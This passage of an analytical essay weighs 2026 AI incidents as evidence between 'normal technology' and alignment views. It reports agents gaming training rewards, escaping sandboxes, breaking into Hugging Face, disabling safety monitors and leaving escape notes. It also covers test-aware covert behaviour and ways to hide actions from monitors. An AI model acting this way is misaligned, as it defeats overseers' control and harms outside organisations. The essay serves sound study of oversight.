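One way to reduce the bias is to review old records for what people missed. OpenAI did this after the attack, reviewing millions of records from training and testing, and found new ways the models had been gaming their tasks during training. Some misbehaviour had therefore gone unnoticed until the company had a strong reason to look for it.

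### Correcting only what people see

OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it "has observed", but the selection objection concerns the ones it has not observed. If a company removes only the bad behaviour it can see, the behaviour that remains will increasingly be hard to see.

Suppose a company's models have 100 bad habits, of which 80 are clumsy and 20 are well hidden. In each round of checks, the company finds 90% of the clumsy habits and 10% of the hidden ones, and it fixes everything it finds.

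| Round | Habits found and fixed | Clumsy habits left | Hidden habits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 14.6 |

Nearly three quarters of the hidden habits remain, but the company might think it has almost solved the problem because the number of habits found falls from 74 to about two. A habit can be hidden without any deception, for example when a model misbehaves only in rare circumstances that the tests happen not to include.

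Correcting a model could also teach it to hide bad behaviour that was easy to spot. If a company penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the training rewards the model both for not cheating and for cheating in ways the monitor misses.

*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, praises OpenAI for taking another internal model offline while it built new safeguards. But the post compares patching each incident as it comes, instead of using incidents to find the underlying problem, to sitting on a time bomb. On 5 and 6 July, for example, OpenAI closed the weak points it knew about in its software-installation service, and on 8 July the agents began getting out through another. Removing the rewards for cheating from training would have addressed a cause that the two escapes probably shared.

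A defender of the continuity hypothesis can reply that a company also learns from each discovery where to look. OpenAI says hindsight has made its searches better at finding the kind of behaviour seen in July. If the company in the example learned to find half of the remaining hidden habits in each round after the first, 4.5 would remain after the third round instead of 14.6. The selection objection is therefore strong against anyone who treats a falling number of incidents as proof of safety, but weaker against a company whose monitors improve faster than its models' ability to avoid them.

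### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also hide bad behaviour. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint study of covert behaviour, such as deliberately withholding information that matters to a task. Over one training run, the share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

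The researchers also trained models not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when they knew they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that greater awareness of testing explained part of the improvement.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Imagine a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at a steady rate the rest of the time:

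Measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. At the 20.6% recognition rate found in 2025, misbehaviour in 1% of tests would mean a true rate of about 1.3%. At a 90% recognition rate, the same measurement would mean a true rate of 10%. The 2025 level would distort the results only modestly, but a continued rise would make good results almost worthless. The 20.6% figure is probably an underestimate, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

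The July agents knew they were taking a test and cheated anyway, though they tried to make the cheating look legitimate. Knowing about a test can therefore change how an agent misbehaves without preventing the misbehaviour, and a test of skill may reveal conduct that an obvious test of honesty would not.

Both the 2025 measurements and METR's account of the July agents' motives depended on reading models' reasoning, and OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. Testers may also have less time to design convincing tests. According to an opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, the time AISI gets with a model before release has shrunk from five weeks to five days.

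### Who noticed the July attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI did not recognise until then that its own agents were probably responsible.

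| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software-installation service, which had crashed | 15 |
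| 11 July | Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's live systems | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the incident | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | 1 |

Nine days is a long time compared with the attack itself, which lasted about two and a half days. The earlier dates are worse for the hypothesis, because OpenAI had seen agents break the rules 46 days before the intrusion and did not prevent the intrusion. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or did not understand its importance, in early July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Barkett and colleagues call this kind of information loss between departments structural secrecy. Useful detection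 requires someone to see the behaviour, understand it and have the authority to stop it.

Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with staff who could spot an intrusion and trace it. Smaller organisations may not be able to do this. OpenAI has been telling more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that many of them had not noticed it or did not know where it came from.

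Researchers unconnected with OpenAI also publicised some of the behaviour, documenting the agents' edits to the German coding forum. Engadget quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, testing or use.

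### Faster detection, with gaps

Detection has since become much faster in some cases. In September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, cited by METR's David Rein in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But it took 2.5 hours to stop the run. A delay of that length could still matter, because in July dozens of agents were working together within three hours of the first message on their main board.

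AISI also reacted quickly when its own tests went wrong. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which AISI had deliberately let them use. One agent invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and, within an hour, ended the runs and isolated the machines. That hour does not include the time the agents had been active before AISI noticed the transfers.

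Monitors also do not cover everything. In October METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with the company's permission and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. METR also found settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a method an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its recent actions from the monitor. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

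Rein agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour. The incidents of 2026 left plenty of evidence in agents' reasoning, logs and other records of their activity. But he worries that these records help only as long as agents cannot alter them. He recommends treating everything a potentially hostile agent produces as untrustworthy, and protecting the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical part of a company's security.

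The July agents came close to some of those systems. Sabin reports that they could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including login details for sensors belonging to the company's security-monitoring tool. An agent that wanted to go unnoticed could have found these very useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's word "incompetent" may also be too strong. The July agents seldom tried to hide from people, so the traces they left are weaker evidence of incompetence than traces left by agents that were trying hard to hide.

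Investigations now depend on AI. METR's team, for example, could not have read the July records by hand in the time they had. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI system that helped them, but he thinks that will probably change with future systems. The evidence that agents are bad at hiding misbehaviour would then come partly from AI systems that might have a reason to help them hide it.

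### What companies changed

OpenAI first responded by shutting down the research model, rebuilding the compromised systems, delaying the release of GPT-6 Astra and suspending some training for two weeks in August. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly shown more deception in internal tests than its predecessors.

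The best evidence for the correction claim is that a company gave up a planned product because of how it behaved in tests. But the pauses did not end the development of more capable models. By December AISI had published results for a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also decided alone when to stop and on what terms to resume.

Companies have also voluntarily accepted more outside scrutiny. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff.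 An evaluator with that access could have passed word of the message board from the team that saw it in May to the leaders who needed to know.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, and it acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled.

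### What governments changed

In the United States, the main federal response by December was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of protection, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists as internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

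The companies added deadlines to the accord on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors falls 164 days after OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and in October an agent running on each model weakened the company's monitoring.

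Federal agencies have gone further than the accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October to report rogue behaviour. The administration also expects to approve advanced models before release. This approval requirement could be the most important change in practice, but Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the government had not published the framework for it, so the public could not tell which models it covered.

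Congress had passed none of the major AI bills by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. Because AI is advancing so fast, Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

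A correction can easily miss the failure that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a structured test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the bill as written would probably not have applied to it.

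The politics may now favour stronger AI rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may act faster than Congress. Several states have already begun passing AI laws, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on a federal law or on whether it should override state laws.

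### Whether practice has changed

The companies have changed their practices, most clearly in how quickly OpenAI can spot a misbehaving agent and how soon it tells the public. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because small incidents did create strong pressure, which led to action.

By December their framework had only partly passed the test they set for it, which was whether companies would change their behaviour in meaningful ways. The continuity view depends on corrections that last after public attention fades, as aviation rules do between crashes. Most of the corrections made in 2026 will last only if companies continue to want them. A company could later widen an agent's access, narrow an evaluator's or resume a paused training run without breaking any law written to prevent it. Some of the changes have also been too recent or too private for outsiders to check, including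 the repairs to OpenAI's monitoring and the government's system for approving models.

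## Which observations would favour each side

Both sides have explained the incidents of 2026 in terms of their own views. Either side can do this with almost any event afterwards, so it is more useful to compare how likely each would have thought the event beforehand.

### Weighing an observation

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one view than under the other. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have flu or a cold. If 80% of people with flu run a high fever and 10% of people with colds do, a high fever has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of flu (0.8/0.1). It moves the doctor's odds of flu from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89% (8/9). A runny nose would barely change the odds, because most people with either illness have one.

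New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives the alignment view and the normal-technology view even odds, and considers three possible events over the next few years. The probabilities below are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor did not put numbers on their predictions in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Observation | Probability under the alignment view | Probability under the normal-technology view | Likelihood ratio | Alignment view moves from 50% to |
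|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks out through lax security | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| An agent that passed its tests cleanly does large harm in secret | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| The years pass without any such secret harm | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 45% |

If an AI escaped through lax security, that would only slightly favour the alignment view. Both sides expect firms to be careless, though an agent trying to get out would find more of the gaps. If an AI secretly caused harm after tests had found no problems, that would be much stronger evidence for the alignment view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behaviour to appear early.

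The third row covers the case where the event in the second does not happen. This moves the odds only a little because, on these figures, even the alignment view gives secret harm just a 20% chance in the period. The person in the example will therefore probably become slightly less confident in the alignment view, with a small chance of becoming much more confident. The chance of secret harm is 10.5%, the average of 20% and 1%, so the person's expected confidence is 10.5% of 95% plus 89.5% of 45%, or about 50%, which is where it started.

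At the same ratio, eleven quiet periods in a row would lower the probability of the alignment view from 50% to about 9%. But people who hold that view expect the danger to grow with capability, so a quiet period with very capable agents should be stronger evidence against it than one with weak agents.

The result also depends on the probability someone starts with. A sceptic who gives the alignment view a 10% chance would move to 13% after the breakout, to 8% after the quiet years, and to 69% after one case of secret harm.

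People could reasonably dispute the figure of 0.01. If the tests were weak, a harmful agent could pass them without hiding anything, and someone who holds the normal-technology view might put it at 0.1. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and the same event would raise a 50% probability only to 67%. To avoid this argument after a disaster, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a clean test.

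Secret harm might also go undetected, which would make a clean record less informative. If investigators would discover only half of such cases, the probability of quiet years rises to 0.9 under the alignment view and 0.995 under the other. Quiet years would then lower a 50% credence in the alignment view only to 47%.

Treating related incidents as independent evidence overstates their weight. Five independent breakouts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, would have a combined ratio of about 5.4 and move a 50% probability to 84%. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 were not independent, because they came from one company that trained its models in similar ways. Each incident after the first therefore adds much less evidence.

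The calculation also compares only two views. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that institutions will gradually stop needing people, would expect quiet years too. Those years would be evidence against a treacherous turn, but they would not show that society was safe.

### Why ordinary failures separate the views so little

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. To their surprise, they found none. The joint article that followed in Asterisk in November explains that both groups think AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI, so they expect much the same from the systems that come before it.

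Both sides think that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems could match or beat experts on every capability benchmark that the developers of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 used to describe those models. They would also not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an agent still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might get distracted, fail to book and then lie about having finished.

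A record test score, a bungled booking and a false report of success are each about equally likely under both views, so none of them is much evidence for either. The same is true of finding that a model's evaluations missed some misalignment, since both sides expect that to keep happening.

A failure can be stronger evidence if it happens later. Daniel Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors think developers will plausibly fix the flaws that make an AI bungle a booking within five years, and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. A bungled booking in 2026 fits both forecasts, but if such errors are still common in 2036, that would count against the shorter forecast.

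Both groups could also be wrong. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. That single result may not count as independent discovery, depending on how much people contributed. But if AI makes many such discoveries before 2029, the AI 2027 group will have been less wrong, because it agreed with the forecast "only barely".

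A description chosen after an event does not help decide between the two views. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to the July attack on Hugging Face. The term fits, but it would fit nearly any accident with many interacting agents, including one in which the agents were hiding their goals. The two interpretations that Contraptions describes, machine autonomy and poor isolation, have the same problem unless their supporters say what they expect to happen next.

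### What each side said would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor have been the more explicit. They have named several developments that would count against their view or that people should watch:

- **Strong AGI within a decade.** They conceded this in the joint article, though they regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, which a company could not build in a laboratory just by making language models larger.
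- **A sudden break, such as recursive self-improvement.** Narayanan told the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026 that their framework is correct and useful "unless and until" one occurs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).
- **Rapid adoption in consequential work.** In 2025 they had seen no examples of this, even where no regulation stood in the way, and called the speed of adoption a key measure to track.
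- **AI that is much better than trained people at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests.** They predict that neither will happen.

The second item, recursive self-improvement, needs a definition before it can serve as evidence. Narayanan points out that a company could claim it if a language model suggested small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning the automatic tuning of a system's settings, which researchers have done for years. At the other extreme, a system might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI worldwide. He expects self-improvement in the near future to make AI faster and cheaper, since a computer can check those gains, but not creative. Only a system that came close to replacing that human creativity would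 count clearly against his view.

His team has been working on a way to tell these apart. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research question that people have already answered in a paper that isn't online yet, so the agents can't copy the answer. The people who spent months on the question can then judge the results. The questions are fairly open-ended, so they test judgement as well as technical skill.

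The normal-technology view is partly advice about how to treat AI, and observations can't refute that part. Narayanan said in July that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian whether or not the systems were aligned. If firms brought about that future, his prediction that people will stay in control would be wrong, but he could still argue that people should have stayed in control.

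The AI 2027 authors gave dates in the joint article, but did not name a result that would change their minds. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kokotajlo's median implies a 50% chance that strong AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2030. If Narayanan and Kapoor are nearly certain that it won't have, its absence then would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 for his forecast against theirs, and would reduce even odds on his forecast to about 33%. It would reduce the odds on Lifland's forecast much less.

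Forecasters can also move their dates. When AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, the three medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two, so each moved by two to four years within months. They were right to respond to new evidence, but a forecast that is postponed every year can never be tested. It would be fairer to score the dates each person first published. That would still test only the timetable, not whether very capable systems hide their goals.

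Makrehchi proposes five tests, each of which could favour either side. Two, mentioned earlier, are whether trends still predict performance and whether oversight still reduces harm. On the other three, continuity would be in doubt if AI systems substantially improved their own training without human oversight, if computing power, energy and data stopped holding them back, or if jobs, schools and laws were in turmoil within months when they usually adapt over years. Only the oversight test concerns failures directly. Very fast progress could count against continuity on the other four even if AI accidents still came from carelessness and bad incentives.

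### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. They think skilled people already do many other tasks, such as persuasion and forecasting, about as well as anyone could. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own self-interest. This prediction matters for safety because people maintain most of the limits on what AI can do.

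*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In three experiments, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They compared each group's effect with that of a conversation on a neutral subject.

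| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, and they could win up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for coaching on how the AI had beaten them, and none overtook it. But the AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It usually replied almost at once, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from giving people more information, true or false, in the same time. A group's persuasiveness depended more closely on how many factual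 claims it made than on how many were accurate.

This contradicts part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They accept that machines are faster than people but think speed is irrelevant in most areas. In text conversation, speed was enough to beat world champions. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, so the human persuaders might have narrowed the gap with simple tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor allow for in their prediction.

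The fourth experiment is a closer test of the prediction because it measured donations, whereas people can change their opinions about policy without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

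Giving away 21p leaves someone slightly poorer, but it is doubtful that this counts as acting against self-interest, since people often give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection in 2025 about an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, so they did not invent it to escape the new result. They wanted to know whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes in their own study as low. When they offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

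How much the result favours the alignment view depends on whether donating counts as acting against self-interest. Suppose the alignment view gave a clear AI victory a probability of 0.9. If donating counts, the normal-technology view might have given it 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, which raises the probability of the alignment view from 50% to 82%. If donating does not count, the normal-technology view might have given it 0.8, and the probability rises only to 53%. The second reading is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, so their prediction still stands. But their reason for it, that trained people are already near the limit, looks much weaker.

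A company could run a more direct test with staff who had agreed to occasional security drills. AI systems and professional security testers would each try to talk employees into revealing a password or skipping a safety check. The employees would have a clear interest in refusing, and giving in would harm no one. Real cases are a poor substitute because they don't compare AI with trained people, as the prediction does. This includes the several suicides that reports have linked to long conversations with chatbots.

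### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove.

The Brier score, often used in forecasting tournaments, can make this argument precise. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a perfect forecaster will say 70% and score 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), while someone who says 60% will score 0.22. If world events are mostly like this, a much better mind would have almost no advantage.

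Nobody knows how much of the error is really due to chance. In his July lecture, Narayanan compared many tasks to predicting the weather a year ahead, which chaos theory shows to be practically impossible. But people can also mistake the limits of their own ability for limits on what can be predicted. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at around 40% before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90%. If AI systems averaged 0.10 on questions where the best human teams averaged 0.21, that would show that much of what looked like chance was something people had missed.

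By 2026, language models forecast better than the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It projected that AI would draw level by mid-2027 if progress continued at the same rate. Drawing level would fit the prediction that AI will not forecast meaningfully better than superforecasters, but continued improvement at the same pace after that would count against it.

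The Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which AI systems can answer the same questions as people, is a suitable setting, but who wins is weak evidence because some of the hundreds of human entrants will do well by luck. A better test would compare each AI system with the combined forecast of many skilled people over several tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not settled how much to allow for known human weaknesses. One is poor calibration, for example when events that someone calls 70% likely happen only 60% of the time. If AI won only because it was better calibrated, a simple correction to the human forecasts might remove its lead.

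Forecasting tournaments could also test the broader claim that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. Narayanan describes a race between people with AI and AI acting alone. That race is over in chess, where a person can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves. If people still improve on the AI's forecasts, firms have a commercial reason to keep them involved. Otherwise, firms save money by leaving them out, and human control depends more on law than on markets.

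### Safeguards, fixes and concealment

Three measurements concern AI failures more directly, and researchers could begin all of them with present systems.

The first observation is whether known safeguards would have prevented an incident. In hindsight, it is too easy to name a measure that would have worked, since switching the computers off would prevent nearly any AI failure. Investigators would need to write a checklist in advance and include only measures that leave agents able to do their work. After an incident, they could rerun it in a copy of the environment with every measure on the checklist in place.

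Suppose the normal-technology view implies that the checklist would stop 90% of incidents, and the alignment view implies that it would stop only 60% once agents are close to strong AGI. If it would have stopped 18 of 20 independent incidents at that stage, the evidence favours the normal-technology view by about 92 to 1. If it would have stopped only 14, the evidence favours the alignment view by about 14 to 1. The same count today would be much weaker evidence, since AI 2027 also predicts that outside controls will work on weaker systems. It is therefore more useful to measure whether the share falls as agents improve.

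The second measurement is whether fixes carry over to new settings. Suppose developers train a model to stop hiding its mistakes. The rate of hiding drops from 10% to 1% in situations like those used in training, but only from 10% to 6% in situations that outsiders designed, so less than half of the improvement has carried over. Poor transfer would favour the alignment view, because it would suggest that the model had learned in which situations to behave well. Training on too narrow a range of examples could cause the same result, so the evidence would be stronger if transfer stayed poor after developers had widened the range.

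Nobody has good measurements of this for the 2026 incidents. OpenAI and AISI got very different results for GPT-6 Astra, but they used different tests, and neither compared the model before and after the same fix. Evaluation awareness could also make a fix look better than it is.

The third is whether concealment grows with capability. Reuters reported, as quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. Reuters also reported that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests. It could not establish whether any of this was connected to the July attack. The notes are troubling because a later agent could learn from an earlier one, but people did find them, and a few cases can't show a trend.

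Even when people find a case, outsiders depend on the company to disclose it before they can weigh it as evidence. *AI #185*, a weekly round-up of AI news, points out that the timeline of the July attack looked different once the earlier wiki edits, which OpenAI had kept quiet, became public.

Researchers could avoid both problems by letting each new model try to hide certain actions from the best monitor available, and measuring the share that the monitor misses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve detection as well as deception, so they would predict that this share will stay level or fall. On the alignment view, it will eventually rise. A model with a hidden aim might deliberately do badly on such a test, so a rising share would be more informative than a falling one.

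### What to watch

The strengths below are judgements. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio below about 2 in favour of the side named, "moderate" means 2 to 5, "strong" means 5 to 20, and "very strong" means about 20 or more. The last column describes the position in December 2026.

| Observation | Side it favours | Strength | How to measure it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that passed demanding tests does large harm in secret | Alignment | Very strong | Compare its test record with logs that it could not alter | No known case |
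| Several years pass without such harm | Normal technology | Weak, but adds up | Count the years in which very capable agents were in wide use, and check how well monitors find hidden actions | Too early to count |
| Known safeguards would have prevented an incident | Normal technology | Weak now, strong if it remains true near strong AGI | Rerun incidents with a checklist written in advance | Stricter isolation would have stopped the July attack, but one repair lasted about a day |
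| Fixes fail to carry over to new settings | Alignment | Moderate | Compare the same model before and after a fix, in settings that outsiders designed | Tests disagree, and none measures this directly |
| Concealment grows faster than detection | Alignment | Strong | Ask each new model to evade the best monitor, and count the misses | Individual cases, but no measured trend |
| AI is much better than trained people at persuading others against their interests | Alignment | Moderate | Run security drills with staff who have agreed to them | AI wins on opinions and £1 donations, and harder tests remain |
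| AI clearly beats skilled teams at forecasting world events | Alignment | Moderate | Compare scores over several tournaments | AI was still behind the best people in 2026 |
| People using AI continue to do better than AI alone | Normal technology | Moderate | Give both the same consequential tasks | No longer true in chess, and open in most other work |
| Firms keep general-purpose agents out of high-stakes work until they are reliable | Normal technology | Moderate | Track how many important decisions agents make without review | Reliability is improving slowly, and some firms have not waited |
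| Strong AGI arrives within a decade of 2025 | Alignment, on timing | Very strong | Check whether AI can do virtually every job as well as top people, faster and more cheaply | Nobody has shown a system that meets this definition |
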